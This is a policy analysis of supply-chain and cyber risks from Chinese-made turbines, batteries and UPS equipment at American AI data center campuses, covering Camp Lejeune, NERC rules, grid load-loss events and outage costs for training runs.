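Distribution Strategy Group's *FTAI Aviation Moves into Data Center Power* and Turbomachinery Magazine's *Baker Hughes Lands 76-Unit NovaLT16 Order From Dynamis for Data Center Power* (2026) both link demand for on-site turbines to long waits for grid connections.

Buyers who turn to the established turbine makers then face another wait. GE Vernova, the American manufacturer, has orders into 2030 or 2031, and about a fifth of its gas-power orders come from data center and AI projects, according to 证券时报's *002353，签下近百亿元重大合同！*. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are all expanding production, and the shortage has brought the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia back to the American market, according to Patel (2026) in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*.

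J&F promised to deliver its whole order within 16 months, which it can do because FTAI converts existing jet engines and doesn't have to wait for new turbines. FTAI also says its mobile sets take less than two weeks to install, compared with 12 to 18 months of construction for a large conventional turbine. Those are the seller's figures, but a trailer-mounted machine should certainly be quicker to set up. Price is unlikely to be the main attraction, because Jereh has raised its prices several times in 2026.

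Buyers can get small, fast turbines without using a Chinese packager, though they may have to wait longer. In July 2026 the American company Dynamis announced an order for 76 Baker Hughes turbines, totaling about 1.3 gigawatts, for data centers and oilfields (Power Online, *Dynamis Power Solutions Awards Baker Hughes Major Power Generation Order*).

### What Jereh makes and what it buys

Jereh is mainly a packager. It takes another company's turbine, connects it through a gearbox to an electrical generator, and mounts them as a transportable unit. "Chinese-built" therefore describes at most the package, and only loosely if an American plant assembles it.

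The July order is for a 25-megawatt generator set called the Mod-1. Its turbine is a converted CFM56, the engine of many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s (AviTrader, 2026). CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French company Safran, made the original engine and supplies FTAI with parts under an agreement (AviTrader, *FTAI deepens CFM56 aftermarket partnership*). FTAI sells the finished turbine to J&F, a joint venture that Jereh controls and in which FTAI holds a stake. Jereh combines the turbine with the generator and gearbox.

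It is less clear which turbines Jereh is using for the six earlier contracts. 中财网's *杰瑞股份14.65亿美燃机大单落地 AIDC业务规模化爆发* (2026) lists Siemens Energy, Baker Hughes and Kawasaki Heavy Industries as Jereh's turbine suppliers. Jereh's *Data Center & Power Segment* advertises mobile generator sets of 6 and 35 megawatts and a Chinese power plant built around the SGT-A05, a Siemens Energy model. 智通財經 (2025) reported that Jereh and Kawasaki signed a cooperation agreement in December 2025 that covers AI data centers. All the turbine makers identified so far are American, European or Japanese.

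Where the turbine sets will be assembled is also uncertain. FTAI's president said the venture would use Jereh's plants in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and China, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *FTAI Aviation Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). Jereh says it can already assemble turbine sets in North America. A buyer could at least watch the work more easily if it were done in the United States.

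### Which parts could give an outsider control

A turbine turns whether or not anyone sends it a message, as long as it has air, fuel and a working control system. The control system adjusts the fuel valve to keep the generator at the right speed, which determines the frequency of the electricity:

frequency (hertz) = number of magnetic poles × revolutions per minute ÷ 120

A two-pole generator has to turn at 3,600 revolutions per minute to produce power at 60 hertz, the American standard. When a campus is connected to the grid, thousands of other generators help hold that frequency steady. A campus that runs alone has only its own generator controls and any batteries to do this, so a fault in them matters more.

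| Part | Supplier for the July order | Could it give an outsider control? |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine core | FTAI, from CFM56 engines | No |
| Gearbox and generator windings | Jereh or its suppliers | No |
| Voltage regulator | Not public | Yes, over voltage |
| Turbine controls | Not public | Yes, over starting, stopping and output |
| Plant controller, which coordinates the sets | Not public | Yes, possibly over all sets at once |
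| Remote monitoring | Not public | Only if the connection can also carry commands |
| Service staff | FTAI for turbine maintenance; otherwise not public | Yes, through physical access and maintenance computers |

The most important rows are the ones with no publicly named supplier. In the Dynamis order, Baker Hughes supplies the control system along with the turbine, generator and gearbox, so the packager has less reason to write any control software. Jereh may have a similar arrangement with some of its turbine suppliers. For the Mod-1, FTAI has said that Jereh provides the package with its "key components", and named the generator and gearbox but not the controls. Jereh also advertises its own "intelligent microgrid control technologies", the kind of software that runs a whole plant.

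Service contracts can give a supplier as much access as an internet connection. FTAI says every Mod-1 deal it negotiates includes a long-term service agreement on the turbine. Its technicians would replace a worn turbine within two days and overhaul it elsewhere. In the Texas oilfields, GenSystems' own staff operated and maintained two generator sets around the clock, according to Jereh's *Gensystems Announces Successful Deployment of Two Gensets in Midland* (2024). If a data center buys the same service, a Chinese-owned company's staff will operate its generators. That may be safer than an unattended remote connection, because the campus can supervise people on the site, but disconnecting a cable would not end their access.

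There is no public evidence that Jereh has put an implant in a generator or misused its access. As with Chinese inverters, the concern is that Beijing could order the company to use any legitimate access it has. A buyer could greatly reduce that risk by having an American or European company supply the controls and by allowing remote sessions only when the buyer's own staff open them. It is unknown whether any of Jereh's customers have done this.

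### What changes when a campus makes its own power

A campus that generates all its own power depends on a gas pipeline and on the company that supports its generators, rather than on the utility's transformers, relays and transmission lines. A shortage of large power transformers affects it less, although it still needs smaller transformers and switchgear to distribute the power.

FTAI argues that small generator sets need less redundancy than one big turbine, which is right for ordinary breakdowns. Suppose a campus needs 500 megawatts, or 20 Mod-1 sets, and installs 24. If each set is out of service 5 percent of the time and breakdowns are independent, the chance that five or more are down at once is about 0.6 percent.

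That calculation leaves out common-cause failure. If a fault in the shared control software also stopped all 24 sets 1 percent of the time, the campus would be short of power about 1.6 percent of the time, mostly because of the software. The CFM56 has flown more than a billion hours, but as of July 2026 the complete Mod-1 generator set was a prototype running in Miami, and FTAI expected the first deliveries in 2027. In the first years, an ordinary design flaw is more likely than sabotage to cause a shared failure.

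The supply risk is lower for the turbine core, which FTAI can replace from its stock of CFM56 engines without help from China. A gearbox, generator or control board may have to come from Jereh or a supplier that only Jereh knows, so those are the spares to keep on site. The July contract caps J&F's compensation for late delivery at 10 percent of the value of the late equipment, and an idle AI campus could easily lose more than that.

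### Where the grid's cybersecurity rules stop

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the mandatory cybersecurity rules for the American grid in its Critical Infrastructure Protection standards. The standards normally apply to power plants that connect at 100 kilovolts or more and have either a single unit above 20 MVA or a total capacity above 75 MVA. A 500-megawatt plant is far above the total-capacity threshold.

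However, NERC's definition excludes some generators behind the meter. A plant of any size can qualify for the exclusion if it sends no more than 75 MVA net to the grid and has a recognized arrangement for standby power, such as utility service on regulator-approved terms. NERC can still include a particular plant case by case. A plant with no grid connection is outside the standards because the federal law behind them covers only the interconnected grid.

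A campus that regularly sells 200 megawatts to the grid would not qualify for the exclusion, but it would still face fairly light requirements. NERC generally rates a plant below 1,500 megawatts as "low impact", and its supply chain standard, which requires owners to assess vendor risks, covers only plants rated medium or high. A rule in force since April 2026 requires owners of low-impact plants to be able to identify vendors' remote connections and switch them off. This is the most useful of the rules for a Jereh generator, but a plant under the exclusion doesn't have to follow it.

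The exclusion is reasonable for a small factory generator, but less so for a large AI campus. If a 500-megawatt plant fails and the campus switches to its standby service, the utility suddenly has to supply up to 500 megawatts more, so the failure can affect the grid even if the plant never exported any power. The August 2026 order also concerns generation equipment and came five weeks after Jereh announced its largest contract.

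Diesel backup generators are also usually outside these standards. Chinese companies make them, but no good public source documents Chinese diesel sets at a particular US data center. They could be there unreported, because the company that brands a generator set often doesn't make its engine.

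## Chinese batteries at data centers and military bases

In December 2023, the American utility Duke Energy switched off Chinese batteries at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, and later removed them. Congress had pressed for this, but nobody has publicly shown that anyone tampered with the batteries. AI campuses use Chinese battery cells on a much larger scale, sometimes with controls from an American company.

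### The batteries at Camp Lejeune

Duke's battery storage system stood on land the company leased from the base, next to Duke's 13-megawatt solar plant. It could supply 11 megawatts for one hour and entered service in March 2023, according to RenewEconomy. Marine Corps Base Camp Lejeune's *Battery Energy Storage System ribbon cutting* called it the largest battery in the state. The batteries came from CATL, the world's largest maker of lithium-ion batteries, though Duke bought them through other companies.

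On December 1, 2023, 27 members of Congress, all but one of them Republicans, asked the defense secretary to reverse the installation. They wrote that CATL was close to China's leadership and "could introduce malware into large-scale power storage stations" (Rubio and Gallagher, 2023). They also asked whether the system needed data connections to CATL's servers in China and whether CATL employees would maintain it. Those were the right questions, but the lawmakers cited no tampering or suspicious parts.

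Duke told a local congressman that it disconnected the batteries the same day (Office of Congressman Greg Murphy, *Murphy Meets with Duke Energy on Chinese Batteries Used at Camp Lejeune*, 2023). In February 2024 Duke said it would replace them with batteries from an American or allied supplier. Rubio and Moolenaar (2024) wrote on August 28 that the batteries had been removed "earlier this year", so the removal probably happened between February and August. The House Select Committee on the CCP credits the Defense Department with the removal, but Duke owned the batteries and announced the decision, "in partnership with" the Navy.

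### How CATL and Duke answered

Martina (2023) reported in *Duke Energy disconnects CATL batteries from Marine Corps base Camp Lejeune* that CATL called the accusations "false and misleading". The company said the storage products it sold in the United States were "passive", had no communication interfaces and had passed American security reviews. The Chinese embassy objected to the US "politicizing trade and investment cooperation."

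Energy-Storage.news' *CATL battery storage unit disconnected at Marine Corps installation* (2023) explains CATL's argument more fully. CATL sells batteries to system integrators, which assemble complete storage systems and connect them to the grid. CATL said that grid operators' own protections would then prevent it from accessing the grid.

"Passive" is accurate for a cell but doubtful for a complete battery container, which has to send voltage and temperature readings to the equipment around it. CATL may have meant that its products had no connection to the outside world. That is plausible, but whether it is true depends on how each integrator builds the system. According to the Idaho study, monitoring connections are usually poorly documented. A Reuters source later claimed, without naming the makers, that experts had found undocumented cellular radios in some Chinese batteries.

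Duke said the batteries had no connection to the base's network. That addresses the risk of spying on the Marines but not the risk of disrupting the power supply, because the batteries were connected to Duke's own system. Duke said that connection had strong safeguards and that it did not consider the equipment a threat. An 11-megawatt battery is also far too small to destabilize a large grid. In 2023, Europe's grid withstood a sudden loss about 240 times as large.

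At least five Duke executives met the House committee's staff in January 2024 and said they were confident the batteries were secure (Martina, 2024, *Duke Energy to remove Chinese battery giant CATL from Marine Corps Base*). They had a commercial reason to say so, since Duke was considering CATL batteries for about two dozen other projects. A few weeks later, Duke gave in and agreed to remove the batteries, and it promised to stop specifying CATL products for its civilian projects by 2027. Camp Lejeune is therefore good evidence that Chinese batteries can cause a company political trouble, but almost no evidence about whether they are secure.

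### The Pentagon's battery bans

Congress passed a wider restriction three weeks after the lawmakers' letter. From October 2027, the Defense Department may not buy batteries from CATL, BYD, Envision Energy, EVE Energy, Gotion High Tech or Hithium Energy Storage Technology, as The Standard's *BYD and CATL face hit in Pentagon batteries ban* reports. The ban is section 154 of the annual defense law for fiscal 2024, according to OpenSanctions' *US-NDAA-154*.

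The ban does not cover commercial purchases, according to Bloomberg Law's *US to Ban Pentagon Battery Purchases From China's CATL, BYD* (2024). It might not have stopped the Camp Lejeune project, because Duke bought those batteries and the Pentagon only leased out the land. For such cases, the Pentagon told Rubio in March 2024 that it would require its partners to use American or allied components "to the maximum extent possible", according to Notebookcheck's *U.S. Department of Defense proactively eliminating Chinese battery energy storage systems*. AI companies that sell the Pentagon access to their models are a different case, because the Pentagon is not buying the batteries at their data centers.

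A second ban, in the defense law of December 2025, covers any company under Chinese jurisdiction. The law firm Pillsbury says the ban will apply to new acquisitions from January 2028, to standard batteries from 2029 and to existing acquisitions from 2031. The exceptions include batteries that a company outside the restricted group assembles without licensed Chinese technology, if more than 95 percent of the cost comes from permitted sources.

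This later ban applies to "functional cell components". The statute's definition, which CustomsMobile reproduces, lists materials such as cathodes, anodes, separators and electrolyte salts, but does not mention management electronics, inverters or control software. The ban should therefore do more to reduce the military's dependence on Chinese supply than to prevent remote interference.

### What batteries do at an AI campus

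Besides the UPS batteries that supply power until the generators start, a data center campus may have larger battery storage systems outside the buildings. The larger systems can cover longer interruptions and smooth the swings in power demand from AI training.

In a large training run, thousands of processors calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results. The site's power demand falls during each wait and jumps when the calculations resume, sometimes within a second. A gas turbine cannot easily follow such changes, and a utility may not accept them. A battery can discharge during the peaks and recharge during the dips, so the grid or generators supply a nearly constant load.

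This takes very little stored energy. Suppose a battery has to cover a swing of 100 megawatts for two seconds:

100 megawatts × 2 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 0.06 megawatt-hours

Tesla's newest large battery unit, the Megapack 3, stores 5 megawatt-hours, about 90 times as much. A campus still needs many units, because each can deliver only a limited amount of power at once. Their inverters must also respond quickly and at the right moment, which depends on software. Changing that software so that the batteries charged during the peaks would make the swings worse.

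### Colossus's Megapacks and their Chinese cells

Tesla Megapacks began arriving at xAI's Colossus 2 in 2025. The order was worth more than $375 million, according to Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II*. (The entire Camp Lejeune battery stored about as much energy as two of the latest Megapacks.)

Tesla is American, but it buys most of the cells for its storage business from China. Energy-Storage.news reported that Tesla's finance chief said so in April 2025, and the site's *Tesla reports declines in quarterly energy storage revenues and deployments* quotes the company saying it again in spring 2026. The Colossus deliveries came between those two statements. American Machinist's *Tesla and LG Aligned for LFP Cells* names CATL and BYD among the suppliers, and Notebookcheck reports that every Megapack from Tesla's factory in Lathrop, California, uses CATL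 batteries. No public record identifies the cells in xAI's units, but they are very probably Chinese and most likely from CATL.

Tesla sells the Megapack as a complete unit with its own inverters and control software. It has not published where all the electronic parts come from, but some are probably Chinese, as in nearly every power conversion system on California's approved lists.

| Layer | What it does | Can it take commands? | Camp Lejeune | Colossus 2 |
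|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Store energy | No | CATL | Very probably Chinese |
| Battery management system | Measures voltage and temperature; disconnects unsafe batteries | Yes | Not public | Tesla |
| Inverter | Converts the current and sets how much flows in or out | Yes | Not public | Tesla |
| Site controller | Tells all the units when to charge and discharge | Yes, for the whole site | Not public | Tesla, possibly with a campus controller above it |
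| Remote monitoring | Sends data to the maker or operator | Only if the connection also carries commands | Duke; any others not public | Tesla |

A battery cell has no processor or receiver, so a maker that deliberately weakened its cells would have little control over when they failed. The battery management system needs the most careful checking, because a battery maker may supply it along with the cells. A buyer of finished Chinese battery containers can get Chinese management software even if the inverters and site controller are American.

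### What American controls change

When Tesla supplies everything except the cells, CATL has no firmware to update and no declared connection to the site, so Beijing could not switch off Colossus's batteries by giving CATL an order. Someone could still hide a device in a Chinese circuit board that Tesla buys, but tampering with another company's product is harder to arrange than misusing a manufacturer's normal access. Benich and colleagues recommend this separation between the cell supplier and the rest of the system as a "firebreak".

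The vendor still has remote access, but that vendor is now Tesla. A hacker who broke into Tesla's systems might reach many sites at once, as Bitdefender's researchers could have done through Solarman's platform. Tesla's separation of monitoring from control should make this harder. Beijing also has some commercial influence over Tesla, which has factories in Shanghai, but making an American company sabotage a site in Memphis would take much more than that.

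American controls do not prevent defects in the cells. Thousands of cells from one production line can share a defect, accidental or deliberate, that makes them wear out early or catch fire. A good management system can detect many such faults and disconnect the affected batteries, but the campus still depends on China for replacements and for any expansion.

### China's share of American battery imports

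China supplied 66.5 percent of US lithium-ion battery imports in the second quarter of 2026, up from 60.3 percent in the first quarter but down from 77 percent a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *US lithium-ion battery imports rebound in Q2 despite trade friction* (2026). S&P Global reports total imports by weight. If the shares are also by weight, the United States imported about 144,000 metric tons of batteries from China that quarter, about 22 percent less than a year earlier but almost 40 percent more than in the previous quarter.

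The Coalition for a Prosperous America puts China's share at 59 percent. Its figure may differ because it covers a different period or measures value. Both figures include batteries for cars and electronics. Neither measures the share at AI campuses, which could be higher because large storage systems mostly use lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, and Chinese companies are especially strong in these.

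American production of these cells is growing quickly. LG Energy Solution, a South Korean company, told investors in July 2026 that it was on course for more than 50 gigawatt-hours of annual LFP capacity for storage in North America by the end of the year. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *US battery imports fall to five-year low* forecasts American battery demand of 182 gigawatt-hours in 2026, with 37 percent, or about 67 gigawatt-hours, for stationary storage. LG's factories could meet roughly three-quarters of that storage demand at full capacity, though new factories rarely run at full capacity at first.

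Tesla has agreed to buy cells from LG's plant in Lansing, Michigan, where production for the Megapack 3 is due to begin in 2027, according to Supply Chain Dive. The Megapacks that xAI received in 2025 therefore could not have used those cells. Tesla's own American LFP production was still in an "early ramp" phase in July 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Tesla's energy division gross margin declines 19% despite battery storage deployment rebound*.

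Cells made in Michigan may still contain Chinese materials. The coalition says China makes 99 percent of the world's LFP cathodes, and CSIS's *A New Phase for the U.S. Battery Industry* puts the American share of global lithium processing at under 1 percent. Tesla has started up a lithium refinery and a cathode plant, but American companies will probably replace Chinese cells well before they replace Chinese cathodes. *America's Data Center Boom Must Not Depend on Chinese Batteries* (Edmondson and Bazilian, 2026) calls for a domestic supply chain for this reason.

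### UPS batteries

No good public figures show who makes the UPS batteries inside American data centers or what share of them have Chinese cells. Many UPS systems still use lead-acid batteries, which American factories make in large numbers and which the import figures above leave out. Newer systems increasingly use lithium-ion batteries, and operators that put batteries in every server rack will need many more of them.

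The best-known UPS brands are American or European, but another company may have made the cells or the management board. The August 2026 order specifically includes UPS systems as well as battery storage, according to Batteries International's *US declares ‘national emergency’ amid fears of cyber attacks on BESS* (2026). To learn its exposure, an operator will have to ask the UPS supplier who made each component and who can update the software.

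## What failed or compromised power equipment does to an AI campus

No AI campus is publicly known to have lost power because of Chinese equipment, so the best evidence about the effects comes from ordinary faults. In one such fault, on July 10, 2024, a small part failed on a transmission line, and data centers in Northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power.

### Six voltage dips in Northern Virginia

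According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the event began at about 7 p.m., when a lightning arrestor, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Breakers correctly disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Many line faults clear by themselves, so automatic controls tried three times at each end to reconnect it. Because the short circuit was still there, each attempt pulled the voltage in the area down again, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

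| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrestor failed |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reconnected at once |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | Second attempt, first end |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | Second attempt, other end |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | Third attempt, first end |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | Third attempt, other end |

The voltage dips lasted about a third of a second in total. A battery UPS normally carries the servers through such dips and returns them to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But equipment at many of the data centers also counted the dips. Typically, three within a minute triggered a switch to backup power, and the load stayed there until someone switched it back by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of load dropped off the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

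Counting dips makes sense for a single building, because several in a row may mean a longer outage is coming. The problem arose because many buildings used similar settings. Based on the times NERC recorded, a system that counted dips over 15 seconds instead of a minute would never have counted three.

Power plants were suddenly producing about 1,500 megawatts more than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above its nominal level because less power was flowing through the lines. Operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither change was dangerous, but NERC warned that planners had prepared for sudden losses of generation and not for sudden losses of demand on this scale. The data centers' backup power worked as intended, so most of the servers probably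 kept running.

### Larger losses and new rules

A similar event on February 17, 2025, also involved about 1,500 megawatts, according to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region. Utility Dive reports that NERC gives a figure of 1,800 megawatts for what is probably the same event.

The largest loss of data center load so far came on July 22, 2026. A mechanical failure shut down a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The lower demand on the grid raised the voltage, which caused a second group to drop another 1,099 megawatts. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, and its operators needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits. The second drop is more worrying because the first group's protective settings led to it.

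A single campus may soon be able to cause a loss as large as the one in 2024. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and grids together, reports that 2-gigawatt training sites are already partly operating.

Regulators had started work on this before July 2026. In May, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) called on grid companies to take seven "essential actions", such as collecting data centers' UPS settings and testing new sites before they enter service. Companies had to report their progress but did not have to take the actions. Six days before the July event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order that gave NERC until December 31 to file binding standards.

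NERC's first standards for large computing loads passed their final industry ballot in October. They apply to loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first standards will not specify which disturbances a data center must stay connected through. PJM expects those limits in 2027.

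Texas already has such limits. Since August 1, covered sites have had to stay connected while voltage and frequency remain within set ranges, according to *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) from ERCOT, the state's grid operator. Some older sites are exempt, though ERCOT may sometimes ask them to use less power. A site that breaks the rule faces no immediate penalty but must investigate the cause and then draw up a plan to correct it, with 90 days for each step, Utility Dive reports. Data center companies supported the aim but argued that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. PJM (2026) has proposed similar requirements for sites of 50 megawatts or more, starting in January 2027, with an extra year for existing sites.

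All these rules depend on the owner choosing the right settings. A UPS maker that can update its products remotely may also be able to change how they respond to a dip, at every site that uses them. NERC's May alert comes closest to addressing this. In it, NERC tells planners to treat changed settings in a data center's supply equipment as a reason for new studies, but that works only if the owner notices and reports the change. NERC did not name the makers of the UPS systems involved in 2024.

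### What an outage costs a training run

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months on thousands of processors (GPUs) working in sync. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the partly trained model. If the power fails and no backup power keeps the servers running, the work since the last checkpoint is lost. On average, that is half the interval between checkpoints.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 23 abnormal stops during training on 504 GPUs and found an average loss of 0.98 hours per stop. In one phase of the project, checkpoints were about 2.2 hours apart.

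Interruptions are routine at the largest sites. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, with 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes and restarting takes up to 10, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. The paper also classifies 678 unexpected interruptions on a smaller job with 32,000 GPUs. Faulty memory and other computer hardware caused most of them and cooling caused two, but the list has no category for the power supply.

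A rough calculation gives the cost of a site-wide power failure:

GPU-hours lost = GPUs × (half the checkpoint interval + outage + restart)

If 100,000 GPUs save a checkpoint every hour, a one-hour outage and an assumed three-hour restart would lose 4.5 hours, including an average of half an hour of unsaved work. That is 450,000 GPU-hours, or about $900,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The restart should take longer than Meta's 10 minutes because cooling and every server have to come back first. Even so, the 4.5 hours are only about 0.6 percent of a month, a far smaller share than Meta lost to routine failures under its old method.

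Meta's new method lets most of the site keep training when one part fails. It divides the GPUs into groups that each train a copy of the model on different data, and restarts only the group with the fault. Salpekar and colleagues report that this raises effective training time to 80 percent. They designed it for broken servers, but each group sits within one building, so it should also help when a distribution transformer failure stops part of a site. It would not help if the same firmware fault stopped the UPS modules in every building.

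Such a shared failure is the next most serious harm. The campus might recover in a day or two if the owner can reinstall clean software, but it could take weeks if the devices are ruined or locked. These recovery times are guesses, because neither the Polish attack nor the Deye shutdown involved a data center.

### Damage that takes months to repair

Physical damage to several large machines would be the worst outcome for the campus. The Argonne design includes one spare among its four large power transformers, so losing one would not reduce computing. If two fail, the site has about two-thirds of the power it needs. Running 100,000 GPUs at two-thirds of capacity for six months would lose about 146 million GPU-hours, more than 300 times as much as the blackout above. Six months is optimistic unless the owner can find a used transformer that fits, because the average wait for a new one is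 2.5 years.

Damage of this kind is possible but harder to cause than an outage. The 2007 Aurora test wrecked a generator, and a faulty tap changer has destroyed a transformer. To cause either kind of damage deliberately, an attacker would have to defeat or mislead separate protective equipment, which the campus can buy from a different supplier.

Slow wear is another possible cause, and AI training contributes to it. *From Barrier to Bridge* describes how the power swings of training runs strain transformers and power electronics and speed up metal fatigue in turbine shafts. Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, add that turbine blades can vibrate harmfully when the grid's frequency deviates from normal. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that AI power swings can "cause physical damage" to the grid,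 according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

Generators behind the meter would be the most exposed, especially if bad software stopped a battery storage system from smoothing the load swings. There is no public case of this happening at an AI campus, by accident or design. An owner who records the load at the generators should notice the swings long before a shaft breaks.

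A forced drop in load does less harm to the campus than to its neighbors on the grid. Backup generators may keep the servers running while the grid is left with surplus power. But a grid operator can later restrict a campus that keeps dropping off, as ERCOT may do with older sites that cannot meet its requirements.

### What power data reveals

Compromised power equipment could also be used for espionage, because it measures a site's electricity use, and the pattern of that use contains some information about the site's work. The equipment does not hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model worth stealing.

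Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's incoming supply could detect AI training. They wanted a way for inspectors to verify international AI agreements, but a spy could use the same method. Training makes power draw rise and fall regularly, about once a second, while serving users changes it irregularly. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

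Of eight methods the researchers tried for hiding the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It concealed up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests, training this way also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. All the power data was simulated, and the detection method would misclassify other loads with a similar cycle as training.

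A large battery that smooths the site's demand should make the rhythm harder for the utility to see. But the battery's controller has to follow the swings to cancel them, so a manufacturer with access to its detailed readings might learn more than the utility does. Readings averaged over several minutes would not show the rhythm, but would still show when the site was busy and roughly how much computing it was doing.

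Power readings taken at the processors can reveal more. *Energon* (2025) found that different language models produced distinguishable power traces on data center GPUs. A substation meter measures the combined power of thousands of processors, so this result does not show that a transformer monitor could identify a model.

### From the building network to the servers

The more serious espionage risk is that an intruder could get into a UPS or building controller and move from there to the computers that hold the model weights. This requires a connection between the equipment's network and the computers' network, which a well-designed campus would block or tightly control. No publicly known theft of an AI model began in power equipment. The closest parallel is the Polish attack, in which intruders crossed from a wind farm to a heat-and-power plant over a network that both sites trusted.

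An undocumented cellular radio would be a slow way to steal a large model. Meta's engineers mention a model with 2 trillion parameters, which would take up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it at 10 megabits per second would take 37 days of continuous transmission. Passwords and design documents are much smaller, so the radio could still be useful to a thief who already had access to the servers.

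### Who would gain, and when

A sabotage capability would be most valuable to Beijing in a crisis, for example over Taiwan, when disabling several AI campuses might slow American military work that relied on them. Beijing would have little reason to use it outside a crisis, because doing so would probably expose it. A short outage would also gain Beijing almost nothing, since large training runs already stop often.

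Suppliers have strong reasons not to take part in sabotage in peacetime. Jereh, for example, would probably lose its new data center business if anyone caught it tampering. The threat of losing business is a weaker deterrent in a war, when the trade might end anyway, or if a supplier has already lost its American customers for other reasons while its equipment stays in service. It doesn't deter hackers who sell no equipment, such as those who attacked Poland, or criminals who want a ransom.

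Peacetime sabotage would make more sense for an attacker if it looked like ordinary equipment trouble, such as a series of unexplained shutdowns or a generator that wore out early. Staff at the smaller Polish plant at first blamed a contractor for what was actually an attack. There is no public evidence of such a campaign against an AI company, but a campus that keeps independent records of settings and power readings would be more likely to recognize one.

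Stolen model weights are valuable in peacetime, and a thief, unlike a saboteur, wants the campus to keep running and its staff to notice nothing. Power equipment is a poor way to reach the weights, so a capable intelligence service would probably try employees' accounts or the servers' software first.

Learning when a site is training is much easier, because a supplier with a monitoring contract may already receive the power data that would show it. The supplier would not have to install anything or break into a network, and the customer would be unlikely to find out. The campus can limit what the supplier learns by keeping detailed power readings on its own systems and sending only the data needed to diagnose faults.

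## US and European restrictions from 2020 to 2026

Governments began restricting Chinese power equipment before AI companies were buying much of it, and they have used different criteria. The US Energy Department's December 2020 prohibition depended on which sites the equipment served. A July 2026 decision by the FCC, the communications regulator, depends on where the factory is, while a Lithuanian law depends on who can send commands to the equipment. The August 2026 order depends mainly on who controls the supplier. It covers the widest range of equipment, but its effect on AI campuses is still unclear because the Energy Department has not yet written the rules.

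### The 2020 order and the military sites

On May 1, 2020, President Trump declared a national emergency over bulk-power equipment from companies controlled by hostile foreign governments (Morgan Lewis, 2020). His executive order allowed the Energy Secretary to block purchases and imports that posed too great a risk, but it named no country, and utilities could not tell what they had to stop buying. *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026) quotes the Energy Department's answer that no equipment was prohibited "as of today".

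Martin, a project finance lawyer, reports that some investors nevertheless made developers agree to pay for any equipment the government later ordered them to replace. Many financing documents still contain such clauses. Developers also bought somewhat less Chinese equipment for a while, especially transformers and batteries.

The department had 150 days to write rules. It asked for comments in July, received 98 and missed the deadline. In October an official told POWER, a trade magazine, that a proposal would come "later this fall", but it never came.

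Instead, on December 17, 2020, the department issued a narrower prohibition. It named only China and applied only to utilities that supplied "critical defense facilities" and had received a notice from the department, according to Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux*. It covered equipment at 69 kilovolts or above, from the facility's grid connection up to the next transmission substation. The prohibition took effect on January 16, 2021, and lasted four days, until President Biden suspended the May 2020 order on his first day in office. The department revoked the prohibition in April. The May 2020 order then expired without any regulations, according to Orrick's *Executive Order Restricts U.S. Imports of Certain Bulk-Power System Equipment* (2026).

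### Whether AI campuses could have a similar rule

The same design could protect AI campuses. The government would choose the campuses whose loss would do the most harm and restrict only the equipment that serves them. A few dozen sites need far less equipment than the whole grid, so inspectors could examine a larger share of it.

A rule for AI campuses would create a worse supply problem than the 2020 prohibition for military bases. Bases need few large transformers, so that prohibition would have had little effect on the market. AI campuses probably receive a large part of the Chinese transformers that now enter the country, so the rule would fall on the buyers who have the most trouble finding alternatives.

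Ownership is a bigger obstacle. The 2020 prohibition applied to utilities, and federal law defines "defense critical electric infrastructure" to exclude anything the site's operator owns. That definition suits a military base that buys power from the local utility, but many AI campuses own their substations, batteries and generators. An exact copy of the 2020 rule would cover the utility's transformer outside the campus but not the campus's own inverters, which are more exposed to remote commands.

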